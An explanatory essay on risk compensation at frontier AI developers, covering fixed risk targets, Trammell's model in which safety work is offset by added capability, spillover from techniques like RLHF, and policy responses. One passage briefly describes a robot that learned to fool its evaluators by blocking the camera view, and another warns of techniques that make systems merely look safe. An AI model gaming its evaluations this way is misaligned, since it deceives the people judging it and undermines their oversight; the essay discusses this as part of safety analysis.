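# Fixed risk tolerance at AI developers and the conversion of safety research into speed

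## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk because an activity has become safer. The usual example is a driver with better brakes, who may drive faster and, as *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* describes it, turn the extra safety into an earlier arrival. Since about 2021, researchers who study competition in artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether AI companies do the same. A company that learns to control its systems better could keep building the same systems at lower risk, or it could run the same risk as before by building more powerful ones or releasing them sooner.

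The argument concerns catastrophes, meaning harm on a scale from mass death to human extinction. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) distinguishes accidents, where a system acts in a way nobody intended, from misuse, where somebody uses a system for a purpose such as making a biological weapon. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general AI systems of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Capability covers both how powerful a system is and how widely people use it, so a company can raise it by training a stronger model or by opening an existing model to more customers. Speed means reaching a given capability sooner. Safety work is research or engineering that lowers the chance of catastrophe at a given level of capability, but the developer still chooses the level.

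### The premises

In its strict form the argument has four premises:

1. The developer has a fixed risk target: a level of catastrophic risk that it accepts, and that stays the same when safety improves.
2. The developer perceives the safety gain.
3. The developer can trade the gain for more capability or for time.
4. The developer wants to make that trade.

If all four hold, the developer increases capability or speed until risk returns to the target, so the safety work leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged.

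Research on injury prevention describes similar conditions. In a 2000 lecture to injury researchers, Hedlund surveyed risk compensation, which he described as the theory that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. He concluded that they do so in some settings but not others. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) lists the four factors he thought decisive: whether people can see the safety measure, how much effect they believe it has, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have over the situation. For example, drivers notice better brakes but rarely think about shatterproof windscreens, so only the brakes tempt them to speed up.

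A frontier developer usually knows about its own safety gains, since its staff produce or apply them, and it controls its own release dates. But it can misjudge those gains. Guest and colleagues warn of a false sense of security, in which a technique makes a system look safe without making it so. A developer misled in this way would release sooner because of a safety gain it had not made.

The developer's motive for converting safety gains into speed is harder to take for granted. A company that already builds the most capable system it can, as fast as it can, cannot use a safety gain to build a more capable system or build it sooner. The argument therefore requires that safety concerns lead the developer to choose less capability than it otherwise would.

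### A developer with a 5% target

Suppose a company will accept a 5% chance of catastrophe from its next system and can choose among four levels of capability. A research result then halves the risk at every level.

| Capability level | Chance of catastrophe before the result | Chance of catastrophe after the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 10% | 5% |
| 4 | 20% | 10% |

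Before the result, the company stops at level 2. If it stayed there afterwards, the risk would fall to 2.5%. But level 3 now carries a risk of 5%, so a company with a fixed target moves to level 3 and runs the same risk as before. If it had already built the level 3 system and was holding it back until safety improved, the result lets it release the system sooner. The public gets a more capable system, which may be a large benefit, but the chance of catastrophe doesn't fall.

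The example depends on the research reducing the danger at level 3. If the research had halved the danger at level 2 but left level 3 at 10%, the company would have stayed at level 2 and the risk would have fallen to 2.5%.

Actual companies decide through tests and committees. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, the company checks whether a new model has reached either of two thresholds of dangerous ability. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at "High" could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a model at "Critical" could open new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the safeguards and may recommend release, further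 evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so somebody must judge what is sufficient. Anthropic's first policy of this kind had a similar aim, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The premise of a fixed target is that the people who make these judgments do not become stricter or laxer as safety improves.

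### Partial, full and more than full offset

The offset is the share of a safety gain that riskier behaviour cancels. In the example, the gain with unchanged behaviour would have been 2.5 percentage points. The company with a fixed target cancels all of it, a full offset of 100%. A company that moved only a little beyond level 2, and ended at a risk of 4%, would have cancelled 1.5 of the 2.5 points, a partial offset of 60%. A company that ended at 6% would have cancelled 3.5 points, an offset of 140%, and the world would be in greater danger than if nobody had done the research.

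Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, put the relation into a formula for road safety:

actual safety change = (1 + *f*) × safety change expected if nobody alters their behaviour

When *f* is 0, people do not respond and the measure works as its engineers predicted. The offset is −*f*, so it is partial when *f* is between 0 and −1 and full at −1. Below −1, the measure backfires. In the 60% case, *f* is −0.6, so the expected 50% cut in risk shrinks to 0.4 × 50% = 20%, which takes the risk from 5% to 4%. The formula also allows a positive *f*, where a safety measure makes people more careful and the benefit exceeds the forecast.

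Evans reports an experiment in which drivers in a stationary car judged the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters varied how fast the stationary car could accelerate. The quicker setting gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which offset 74% of the gain. Evans also cites a five-year comparison of 400 painted pedestrian crossings with 400 unpainted ones. Relative to the number of people crossing, cars hit about twice as many pedestrians on the painted crossings. He suspected that the paint made pedestrians more confident than the drivers' behaviour justified.

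Evans disliked the term "risk compensation" because it builds an explanation into the name of an observation. His caution applies to the first premise, since an offset shows that people responded to a safety gain, but not that they were aiming for a fixed level of risk. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) uses "risk compensation" for the behaviour and "risk homeostasis" for the supposed mechanism, a drive to maintain a preferred level of perceived risk.

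In their field experiment, which covered more than 4,500 encounters on the streets of Paris, pedestrians stood 1 to 4 centimetres closer to a stranger who wore a mask. In a virtual-reality test with 64 participants, people came 12 to 18% closer to a masked figure, and those who thought the mask cut the risk most came closest. So perceived risk did drive the behaviour. But participants still rated the danger of infection at their chosen distances 36 to 51% lower with the mask, which is hard to reconcile with a strict risk target. The researchers also calculated that, even if a mask only halved the risk of infection, standing closer would never cancel its protection.

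### Moral hazard and crowding out

Moral hazard differs from risk compensation, although writers often use the terms interchangeably. *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* (Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues, 2021) traces the phrase to nineteenth-century insurance and gives the example of an owner who declines to install fire protection because the building is insured. The insurance doesn't make a fire less likely, but the owner takes less care because somebody else would bear the loss. Risk compensation would be an owner who installs sprinklers and then stores more fuel in the basement because the building seems safer, even though the owner would bear the loss from a fire. An AI developer that expects the public to bear most of the losses from a catastrophe has a weak incentive for caution whether or not safety research advances. A developer that would bear all the losses itself might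 still trade a safety gain for capability.

The two effects can combine. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in the safety of a system that would be very profitable to release. When the system is very unsafe, even a selfish developer withholds it, because a disaster would hurt the developer too. When the system is very safe, release does little harm. Between these extremes, release benefits the developer, which collects the profit and bears only part of the risk, but is bad for society. Safety work that moves a system into that range, and no further, makes a catastrophe more likely. The developer now releases the system because of risk compensation, and does so too early because others bear part of the harm.

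Crowding out happens when outside safety work replaces work that the developer would have done itself. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* makes the same distinction in climate policy, arguing that if talk of artificially cooling the planet weakens efforts to cut emissions, the effect should be called crowding out rather than moral hazard. AI companies have commercial reasons to pay for some safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that build products on an AI system and bear costs when it proves unsafe, so the provider can charge them more for access to a safer one. If a developer planned ten units of safety work, a foundation pays for another ten, and the developer cuts its own effort to four, total safety work rises by four units instead of ten, even if the developer's plans for capability don't change. Under risk compensation, total safety work rises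 by the full ten units, but the developer then offsets the added safety by pushing capability further.

Crowding out and risk compensation therefore call for different remedies. Guest and colleagues advise governments and foundations to favour work that reduces large-scale risks over work that mainly makes AI more useful, partly because companies are less likely to do the former anyway. This advice guards against crowding out but protects less against risk compensation, because a developer can use a safety gain to move faster no matter who funded the research.

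### Where the argument came from

The idea predates the economics that made it famous. According to a passage from the late 1930s that Evans reprints, better brakes shorten a car's stopping distance, but the driver soon learns the new distance and keeps only the same relative margin as before. In 1949 the road-safety researcher Smeed considered the complaint that better roads merely let motorists drive faster. He agreed that they would nearly always tend to do so, but saw no reason why the number of accidents should always stay exactly the same. Much of the later dispute is about that second point. *Wealth inhomogeneity applied to crash rate theory* traces the modern debate to Peltzman, who in 1975 explained the effect by consumers' pursuit of other benefits, and to Wilde, who in 1982 proposed a personal "risk thermostat".

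The argument reached AI through models of technology races. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) credits 2021 work by Robert Trager and colleagues with the term "safety-performance tradeoff", which refers to the choice between a safer system and a more competitive one. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper by Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that race to deploy a risky technology. It finds that when the rivals are holding back from the riskiest versions, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the benefit of making those versions safer. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a related model with Trager, posed the problem as a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems with human values and tell every company about it, yet some years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

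In those models, competition explained much of the result. In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell showed that even a developer without rivals could rationally offset a safety gain fully or more than fully. *AI Safety* (2024) raises a similar worry without relying on a risk target: safety measures postpone failure until AI systems are powerful enough to do more damage, just as chalk lets a climber get higher before she falls.

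### What the argument depends on

A developer might instead hold constant the amount of usefulness it will give up for safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* calls this limited amount a "safety budget". Better techniques then give the developer more safety for the same sacrifice. In the example above, it could stay at level 2 and let its risk fall to 2.5%. A third kind of developer would fix neither its risk nor its budget, and would weigh danger against reward in each decision. Which of these is closest to how frontier developers choose?

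Even if a developer's risk target is fixed, how much safety research speeds up AI depends on how much restraint the developer has to relax. Some safety techniques also make models more useful, and would speed up AI regardless of anyone's attitude to risk. How large this direct contribution is compared with the effect of relaxed caution is an open question. Rivals may learn the same technique and respond by releasing models faster, or they may let capability advance only as fast as safety does. A larger prize could also tempt a developer to accept more risk, which would mean that its target was not fixed.

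It is also unclear what the 5% refers to. If better measurement shows that a system is more or less dangerous than the developer believed, does the developer respond as it would to a real change in safety? And if 5% is the limit for each release, how much risk builds up over ten releases, or over the years in which dangerous systems are in use? The remaining question is empirical. When something makes their work safer, do drivers, pilots and AI companies use all of the gain to go faster, part of it, or none?

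## How one developer turns a safety gain into more capability

The company with the 5% limit keeps its risk constant because it follows that rule. *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) instead models a developer with no risk target and no rivals. The developer weighs the benefits of a more capable system against the danger.

### The developer's choice

The developer releases a single system, which either causes a catastrophe immediately or proves safe. People outside the company have already done an amount of safety work, S. The developer sees S and chooses a level of capability, C. The chance of survival, meaning the chance that the system proves safe, is

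P = exp(−C/S)

where exp(x) stands for the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When C is zero, survival is certain. Capability lowers the chance of survival and safety work raises it. Only the ratio of the two matters, so a developer that doubles C after S has doubled faces the same risk as before. One reader of the post objected that some useful AI poses no threat of extinction at all. Trammell replied that C = 0 can stand for the most capable system that is still completely safe.

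In the model, a catastrophe is worth zero to the developer and survival is worth C + k. Capability, C, is measured in units of benefit to the developer, so each extra unit is worth the same by definition. The constant k is how much better life without the system is than a catastrophe. If k is 1, that difference is worth as much as one unit of capability.

The developer picks the C that maximises its expected benefit:

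exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

Each small addition to C raises the value of survival at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k), and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer keeps adding capability while the gain is larger than the loss, and stops when they are equal. That happens when C + k = S, so the best choice is

C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, the formula gives a negative number and the developer stays at C = 0. Otherwise, putting the choice back into the survival formula gives

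P = exp(−(1 − k/S))

### What the developer has to lose

The effect of safety work now depends on k. The table gives the chance of survival after the developer has made its best choice.

| Value of k | S = 1 | S = 2 | S = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (life without the system is worse than catastrophe) | 14% | 22% | 29% |
| 0 (equally bad) | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 1 (life without the system is better) | 100% | 61% | 47% |

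When k is 0, the developer has nothing to lose, so it sets C equal to S, and the risk of catastrophe is 63% however much safety work anyone does. When k is negative, safety work raises the chance of survival, but a negative k means that life without advanced AI is worse than extinction, which few people think. Trammell considers a positive k typical, and in that case safety work lowers the chance of survival.

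When k is 1, a developer with S at 1 builds nothing and everyone survives. With S at 2, it chooses a capability of 1 and survival falls to 61%. With S at 4, it chooses a capability of 3 and survival falls to 47%. If it had kept capability at 1 while S rose from 2 to 4, survival would have risen by 17 percentage points to 78%. Raising capability to 3 lowers survival by 31 points from that level, an offset of about 178% of the gain. The same increase in S produces an offset of 100% when k is 0 and about 75% when k is −1.

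So the developer with the most to lose responds most strongly. While the system is very dangerous, this developer protects what it already has. As safety improves, it pursues benefits so large that k hardly matters in comparison, and it ends up taking almost the same risks as a developer with nothing to lose. Its chance of survival falls towards 37%. Hause (2006), in *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations*, found a similar pattern in a different model, of potential accident victims, where stronger risk aversion makes the offset relatively larger. He also derived conditions under which the offset exceeds the original safety gain.

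A safety gain can create new danger by making a risky activity common, as happened with aviation. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that if nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, we wouldn't expect constant deaths in crashes, because people would not fly. Trammell further concludes that if planes were still as likely to crash as the Wright brothers' prototypes, there would be fewer crashes than there are today.

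The developer isn't necessarily making a mistake. In the k = 1 case, its expected benefit rises from 1 to 1.21 to 1.89 as S goes from 1 to 2 to 4, even though survival falls each time. The developer could have kept its old plan and had the extra safety, so it changes the plan only when it prefers the new one. If the public valued survival and capability in the same proportions, it would prefer the new plan too. In the "dangerous valley" that Guest and colleagues describe, by contrast, the developer gains from a release that is bad for society. Survival can fall in Trammell's model even when the developer bears the whole loss.

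The harm to others therefore depends on whether the developer undervalues what a catastrophe would destroy. One commenter doubted this, arguing that safety researchers and capability researchers often share the same high hopes for AI and mostly disagree about how large the risks are. Trammell agreed that this disagreement could matter more than preferences, but still expected their preferences to differ. Someone who mainly wants great results in the next few decades has more reason to work on capability than someone who cares equally about distant generations.

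### A ceiling on useful capability

The results so far assume that the developer can always gain from more capability. In practice a more capable system costs more to build and run, and at any given time there is a point beyond which the developer would not go even if safety were no concern. Trammell adds this as a ceiling on C. Suppose the ceiling is 3 and k is 1:

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival |
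|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% |

The developer reaches the capability ceiling at S = 4. After that it has no use for more capability, so further safety work only makes the system safer. As safety work increases, survival falls and then rises, with its lowest point where S equals the ceiling plus k. The recovery is slow, and survival returns to 95% only when S is about 58. A small safety programme can therefore leave the world worse off than no programme, though a large one recovers most of the loss.

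A government could also cap C. If a law held C to 1 in this example, survival would be 61% at S = 2, 78% at S = 4 and 88% at S = 8. Trammell suggests raising S and capping C together to people who expect safety work alone to cause a large offset.

Commercial flying seems to be on the right-hand side of the U. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced crashes per flight, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly beyond perhaps offering slightly cheaper tickets and letting passengers skip the safety video. Heroin may be on the left-hand side. By Trammell's reasoning, its danger keeps most people away from a drug they would otherwise enjoy more than alcohol. If it became as safe as alcohol, more people might use it than now drink, and it could eventually kill more people than it does today.

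A hard ceiling on benefits makes the developer's behaviour change too abruptly. The developer converts every unit of safety work into a unit of capability up to S = 4, and none beyond that. Trammell found this implausible, since planes that were 1% safer would presumably make pilots a little less careful or people a little keener to fly. If benefits level off gradually, gaining the last bit of benefit requires a large and dangerous increase in capability, so the developer always stops slightly short of the maximum and offsets at least a small part of every safety gain with more capability.

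### How much restraint there is to relax

Restraint is the gap between the capability the developer chooses and the capability it would choose if safety were no concern. In the example, it is 2 units when S is 2 and zero once S reaches 4. In the main objection in the comments on Trammell's post, one commenter argued that AI companies were not restraining themselves in any meaningful way and perhaps never would, so the world might go "full steam ahead" until it reached disaster or success. In that case, safety work would reduce risk as intended.

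Trammell accepted that the description fit 2024, when even the most advanced systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, but expected this to change. If a developer could build a system that offered something like utopia but carried a large risk of catastrophe, safety concerns might lead the developer to settle for far less capability than it would otherwise want.

Raising the ceiling in the example illustrates the reply. At S = 8 and a ceiling of 3, the developer is going as fast as it wants to, and survival is 69%. If new technology raises the ceiling to 30, the same developer chooses a capability of 7, leaving 23 units of restraint, and survival drops to 42%. Doubling the safety work to 16 would now lower survival to 39%, whereas under the old ceiling it would have raised survival to 83%. A technique that helped before the breakthrough can therefore do harm after it. If developers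 don't compensate for safety gains today, that is weak evidence about what they will do when more is at stake.

There has been some restraint since 2024. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to make its Claude Mythos Preview model generally available. It instead gave access to partners including Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, and to roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software, to find and fix security flaws. This limited release is a form of restraint because wider use counts as capability. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between the power of AI and people's control over it. These fears suggest that safety is still unresolved for models that already exist, though they are not company decisions.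 This evidence weakens the commenter's objection, but one restricted release doesn't show how much further Anthropic would go if its models were safe.

### Cheaper capability and cheaper survival

Trammell also explains the result by comparing the developer to a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes, where carrots stand for capability and potatoes for survival. The developer has to trade one for the other, and S determines how much survival it must give up for each unit of capability. When S doubles, the developer can have twice as much capability at any given chance of survival, just as the shopper could buy twice as many carrots with the same number of potatoes if the price of carrots halved.

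When k is 0, the developer values P × C, so survival and capability are each worthless without the other. When a safety gain reduces the survival given up for each unit of capability, this developer takes more capability and keeps survival exactly the same. Economists call such preferences Cobb–Douglas. When k is positive, the developer values P × C + k × P, so survival is worth something even without capability. The two goods become partial substitutes, and the same safety gain leads the developer to accept less survival than before in exchange for more capability.

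This explanation holds for any survival formula in which more safety work lets the developer multiply its capability by some fixed number at an unchanged risk. For example, if P = 1 − C²/S and k is 0, survival stays at 67% for every S. The formula P = S/(C + S), which Trammell also offers, has the same property, but survival falls so slowly as capability rises that a developer with S above k would want unlimited capability. If capability had a ceiling, the developer would jump from building nothing to building everything it could when S passed k. The size and suddenness of the response depend on how danger grows with capability, which nobody knows for AI.

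Safety work that helps mainly at low levels of capability can instead reduce how much capability the developer must give up for a better chance of survival. Suppose k is 1 and the developer can build only a medium system, with a capability of 1, or a large one, with a capability of 3. At S = 2, the medium system has a 61% chance of being safe and the large one 22%. The expected benefits are 1.21 and 0.89, so the developer builds the medium system.

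- A general technique raises the chances to 78% and 47%. The expected benefits become 1.56 and 1.89, so the developer switches to the large system and survival falls to 47%.
- A technique that works only on the medium system raises its chance to 78% and leaves the large one at 22%. The developer stays where it is, and survival rises to 78%.

If a later technique made the medium system 97% safe, even the developer that had moved to the large system would switch back, because the medium system's expected benefit would be 1.94, compared with 1.89 for the large one. The chance of survival would rise from 47% to 97%, a larger improvement than one would predict for a developer that kept its plans.

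For this reason Trammell favours, other things equal, work that makes the system a developer was going to release anyway much safer but doesn't do the same for the more powerful one it was afraid to release. Such work is hard to find. At zero capability survival is already certain and safety work can't improve it, so the benefit of safety work must grow as capability rises from zero, at least over some range. One reason to work on the most powerful systems instead is that companies may already put plenty of effort into the medium ones, so outside work there could crowd out their own.

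### Weighing costs against obeying a limit

A developer that obeys a 5% limit behaves quite differently from one that maximises its expected benefit. Under Trammell's survival formula, a 5% risk means that C/S is about 0.051, so a developer that uses its whole allowance sets

C = 0.051 × S

Its capability is proportional to S, and its risk stays at 5% until it reaches the ceiling. The next table compares the two developers, again with k at 1 and a ceiling of 3.

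| Safety work (S) | Maximiser: capability | Maximiser: risk | 5% limit: capability | 5% limit: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 0.10 | 5% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 0.21 | 5% |
| 30 | 3 | 10% | 1.54 | 5% |
| 100 | 3 | 3% | 3 | 3% |

A developer with the limit offsets every safety gain in full until S is about 58, but never by more than 100%. Suppose both developers run a 5% risk, which the maximiser does when S is about 1.05, and safety work then doubles. The developer with the limit doubles its capability and stays at 5%. The maximiser raises its capability about twentyfold and ends up at 41%. A fixed target makes safety research look futile, but in this example it also protects the public from a much larger risk.

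The rule is too permissive when safety is poor and too strict when safety is good, judged by the developer's own values. At S = 1, a developer with k = 1 would be better off building nothing, but the rule lets it run a 5% risk. At S = 4, the rule forbids risks that the developer would consider worth taking. A company could still have good reasons to bind itself, for instance because it distrusts its own estimates or because the public would bear most of the loss.

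But constant risk does not prove that a developer has a risk target. A maximiser with k = 0 and no ceiling runs a 63% risk whatever anyone does about safety, without aiming for that figure. An observer could tell it apart from a developer with a 63% target only if something other than safety changed. If life without the system improved, for example, only the maximiser would become more cautious. *Considerations on speed selection and risk homeostasis in driving* reaches a related conclusion about drivers who choose their speed by weighing its benefits and drawbacks. These drivers keep their risk exactly constant only under very restrictive conditions, but under more general conditions they still use up a considerable part of a safety gain. Risk in Trammell's model is also exactly constant only in a special case, when k is zero and the ceiling is out of reach.

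### A developer that cannot wait

In Trammell's model, the developer can always be safe by choosing C = 0. Redwood Research describes a "rushed reasonable developer" that lacks this option. It shares the values and beliefs of people who worry about safety, but feels forced to build and release AI, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and letting that competitor catch up would be disastrous. Like Trammell's developer, it has no fixed risk limit and trades off two goods, but the goods are different. In one version, "safety" is the chance that the developer's own AI does not cause a catastrophe by acting against the developer's intentions, and "usefulness" is the chance that nobody else causes one.

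A developer like this may relax its caution to make survival more likely. Suppose its own system carries a 10% risk and other people's systems carry 20%, for a total of 30% if we simply add them. A new technique halves the developer's own risk to 5%, which lowers the total to 25% if the developer changes nothing else. By moving faster, it could raise its own risk to 8% but cut the risk from others to 14%, for a total of 22%. This would offset 60% of the safety gain in its own system, but total risk would be lower than if it had kept its original pace. A developer that cared only about avoiding catastrophe would not speed up if doing so raised the total.

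This is the strongest reason to doubt that compensation by a careful developer must be bad. But it depends on the developer being right about how much danger its haste averts, and a company has an interest in believing that its competitors are more reckless than it is. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that other companies will speed up in response.

The same tradeoff can turn gains in capability into safety. According to Redwood Research, a developer that becomes more productive will spend more on safety if each further increase in its rate of progress is worth less to it than the one before. But competitors pick up the same advances through products, new hires, conversations or hacking, which reduces the developer's lead and weakens this effect.

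### Misjudged safety

The calculations above assume that the developer knows how safe its systems are. Suppose instead that it always overestimates the amount of safety work done by a factor of two, so it chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1 and no ceiling, survival is 37% at S = 1, 22% at S = 2 and 17% at S = 4. The developer runs far more risk than it intends to, but as before, more safety work lowers survival when k is positive.

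Misjudging improvements in S makes more difference. When k = 0, a developer that judges S accurately offsets each gain exactly. If it starts with an accurate estimate at S = 1 but treats every doubling of S as a quadrupling, its chance of survival falls from 37% to 14% at S = 2 and 2% at S = 4. If it recognises only part of each improvement, and takes S to be the square root of its true value, its chance of survival rises from 37% to 49% at S = 2 and 61% at S = 4. Trammell therefore prefers safety work that developers underrate. The extreme version would be to raise S in secret, but a developer usually has to know about a technique to use it.

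Guest and colleagues give reasons to expect developers to overestimate safety. They describe a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. They also warn that a technique may work on current systems and fail on more capable ones. In the example with the medium and large systems, a developer might mistake a technique that helps only the medium system for a general one. It would expect a 47% chance of survival from the large system, but the actual chance would be 22%. If nobody had invented the technique, the chance would have been 61%.

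Guest and colleagues recommend outside audits and reversible releases, such as offering a model over the internet while keeping the underlying files. Better evaluations can correct a developer's estimate without changing S, so they differ from the safety research in this model.

### Delay before the response

The order of decisions also matters. In Trammell's model, the developer chooses its level of capability after seeing the safety work. If it committed to a level first and others then added safety work, that work could only raise the chance of survival. Real decisions fall somewhere between these two cases, because companies and researchers keep responding to each other after some delay.

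During the delay, people get the full benefit of the safety work. In the k = 1 example, an increase in S from 2 to 4 raises survival to 78% while the developer stays at a capability of 1, and survival falls to 47% only once the developer has moved to 3. Trammell thinks this is one reason safety measures usually seem to help when researchers study them, and why the offset in practice is probably partial in most cases. Because of the delay, a researcher who sees no change in a company's plans a month after publishing a safety technique has learned little about whether an offset will follow.

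Trammell therefore recommends work in areas where developers take a long time to respond. A developer will respond slowly if it must train a new model before it can use a safety gain, but one that is holding back a finished model for safety reasons could respond as soon as it trusts the new technique.

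## Two ways safety research can speed up AI: better models and relaxed caution

A new safety technique can speed up AI in two ways. In direct spillover, the technique makes models more capable or cheaper to build, so developers would want it even if they had never worried about safety. In offsetting, the technique makes a developer less cautious, so it builds or releases a system it would otherwise have held back.

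Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, can speed up AI in both ways. Trammell suggests that RLHF, by making AI more reliable, may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models. He distinguishes this from the possibility, which the researcher Paul Christiano discussed in 2023, that RLHF itself helped companies develop more advanced capabilities.

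### One curve, two movements

The tradeoff between capability and safety can be drawn as a curve, with capability on the horizontal axis and safety, meaning the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, on the vertical axis. The curve slopes down from left to right because more capable systems are more dangerous. Modeling Cooperation uses a curve of this kind to show the highest performance that companies can achieve at each level of safety. The curve ends on the right at a performance boundary, where any further capability would cost too much.

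Safety work raises the curve, so a developer that keeps its capability the same becomes safer. If the developer offsets, it then moves down and to the right along the raised curve, trading safety for capability. Spillover extends the curve to the right, so the developer can build systems that were out of reach before. Modeling Cooperation leaves spillover out of its model, but notes that a safety improvement might help researchers push out the boundary, which would cancel some of the gain.

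In the earlier example, four levels of capability carried risks of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. Suppose nobody can build level 4 yet, and one developer ignores risk while another obeys a 5% limit.

| New technique | Developer that ignores risk | Developer with a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Level 3, 10% risk | Level 2, 5% risk |
| Spillover only: level 4 becomes possible | Level 4, 20% risk | Level 2, 5% risk |
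| Safety only: risk halves at every level | Level 3, 5% risk | Level 3, 5% risk |
| Both | Level 4, 10% risk | Level 3, 5% risk |

Spillover is most dangerous when it reaches the developer that ignores risk, because that developer builds whatever it can. The developer with the 5% limit won't build level 4 while the risk there is above 5%, even if spillover makes it possible.

When a technique both halves the risk and makes level 4 possible, the developer that ignores risk ends up back at 10%. It has no risk target, but an outsider could think it was aiming for 10%. Constant risk after a safety advance is therefore poor evidence of risk compensation unless the observer can rule out spillover.

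Spillover can also shorten the training needed to reach existing levels. If a technique saved three months of training, even the cautious developer would reach level 2 three months earlier.

### Three tests

Three questions help to tell the effects apart:

- Would the speed-up remain if the developer did not care about risk? If so, it comes from spillover.
- Would it vanish if the developer lowered its risk target in step with the safety gain? If so, it comes from offsetting. In the example, halving the limit to 2.5% would send the cautious developer back to level 2. It would still keep the three months that a cheaper training method had saved. The cut has to match the safety gain, since a low enough target would stop any developer from building anything.
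- Does the speed-up appear in benchmark scores, or only in release dates? Spillover should raise the scores of a model trained with the technique above those of the same model without it. Offsetting leaves that comparison unchanged and appears in earlier releases, wider access or a larger next model.

Researchers can easily run only the benchmark comparison as an experiment. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, recommended something close to it. They used the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general capability that are a side effect of pursuing a safety goal. They argued that such gains have a mixed effect on safety, because a more intelligent system may avoid more accidents but can also do more damage. They therefore asked safety researchers to report a method's effect on general measures, such as image recognition accuracy or Atari scores, alongside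 its effect on safety. Their example was anomaly detection, which flags inputs unlike the model's training data. More accurate image models tended to be better at it, but some methods improved detection without much change in accuracy.

A safety measure that slows development less than the one it replaces is harder to classify. Redwood Research suggests measuring the slowdown by comparing the developer's rate of progress with the rate it would achieve if it ignored the danger from its own AI. Suppose a safety measure slows the developer by 20%, and researchers then find an equally effective one that slows it by only 5%. The developer now progresses about 19% faster at the same level of safety. A developer that ignored risk would gain nothing, since it never used the first measure. The speed-up is therefore a form of offsetting. The developer is no more willing to take risks than before, but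 it chose to progress faster when it could have added further protection.

Making safety measures less burdensome can still be a good idea. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to do this because developers will then include more safety features. A developer that refused a 20% slowdown might accept one of 5%.

### Four kinds of safety work

The table applies the tests to four common kinds of work.

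| Work | Would a developer that ignored risk speed up? | Would a lower risk target cancel the speed-up? | Where would it appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method such as RLHF | Yes, if it makes the model more useful | Only in part | Benchmark scores and release dates |
| Output filter | No | Yes | Release dates and access |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | No | Yes | Release dates and access |
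| Interpretability tool | Only if it helps engineers improve the model | Depends on the use | Either or both |

Training methods are the most likely source of spillover. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that users prefer smarter models, so training on their ratings of summaries, answers and code can make a model more intelligent in general. A company with no interest in safety would still use such a method. A method that only taught a model to refuse requests for help with weapons would have much less spillover, because it adds little that customers want.

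An output filter blocks a model's dangerous answers and leaves the model as capable as before. Filters on incoming requests work similarly. When *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tested how models respond to harmful requests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved perfect scores, but only because the companies' moderation systems blocked the requests before they reached the models. A developer that ignored risk would have no reason to build such a filter. But if a company's policy requires adequate safeguards before it releases a dangerous model, a good filter may be the last requirement it has to meet, and any speed-up would then come entirely from relaxed caution.

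A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could, for example, help somebody make a biological weapon, without changing the model or the danger it poses. A reassuring result may lead a cautious developer to release the model sooner, and an alarming one may lead it to wait. The earlier release depends on the developer's attitude to risk, but it is not strictly an offset, because the evaluation produced no safety gain to cancel.

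Interpretability tools help researchers understand or adjust what happens inside a model. Researchers could use them to find out why a model reasons badly and then build a better one, which would be spillover. They could also use the tools to make a model more honest and then trust it with more. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three methods of adjusting the internal signals of Llama-3.3-70B raised its honesty score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. This improved a safety property, but it doesn't show how a developer would use the more honest model.

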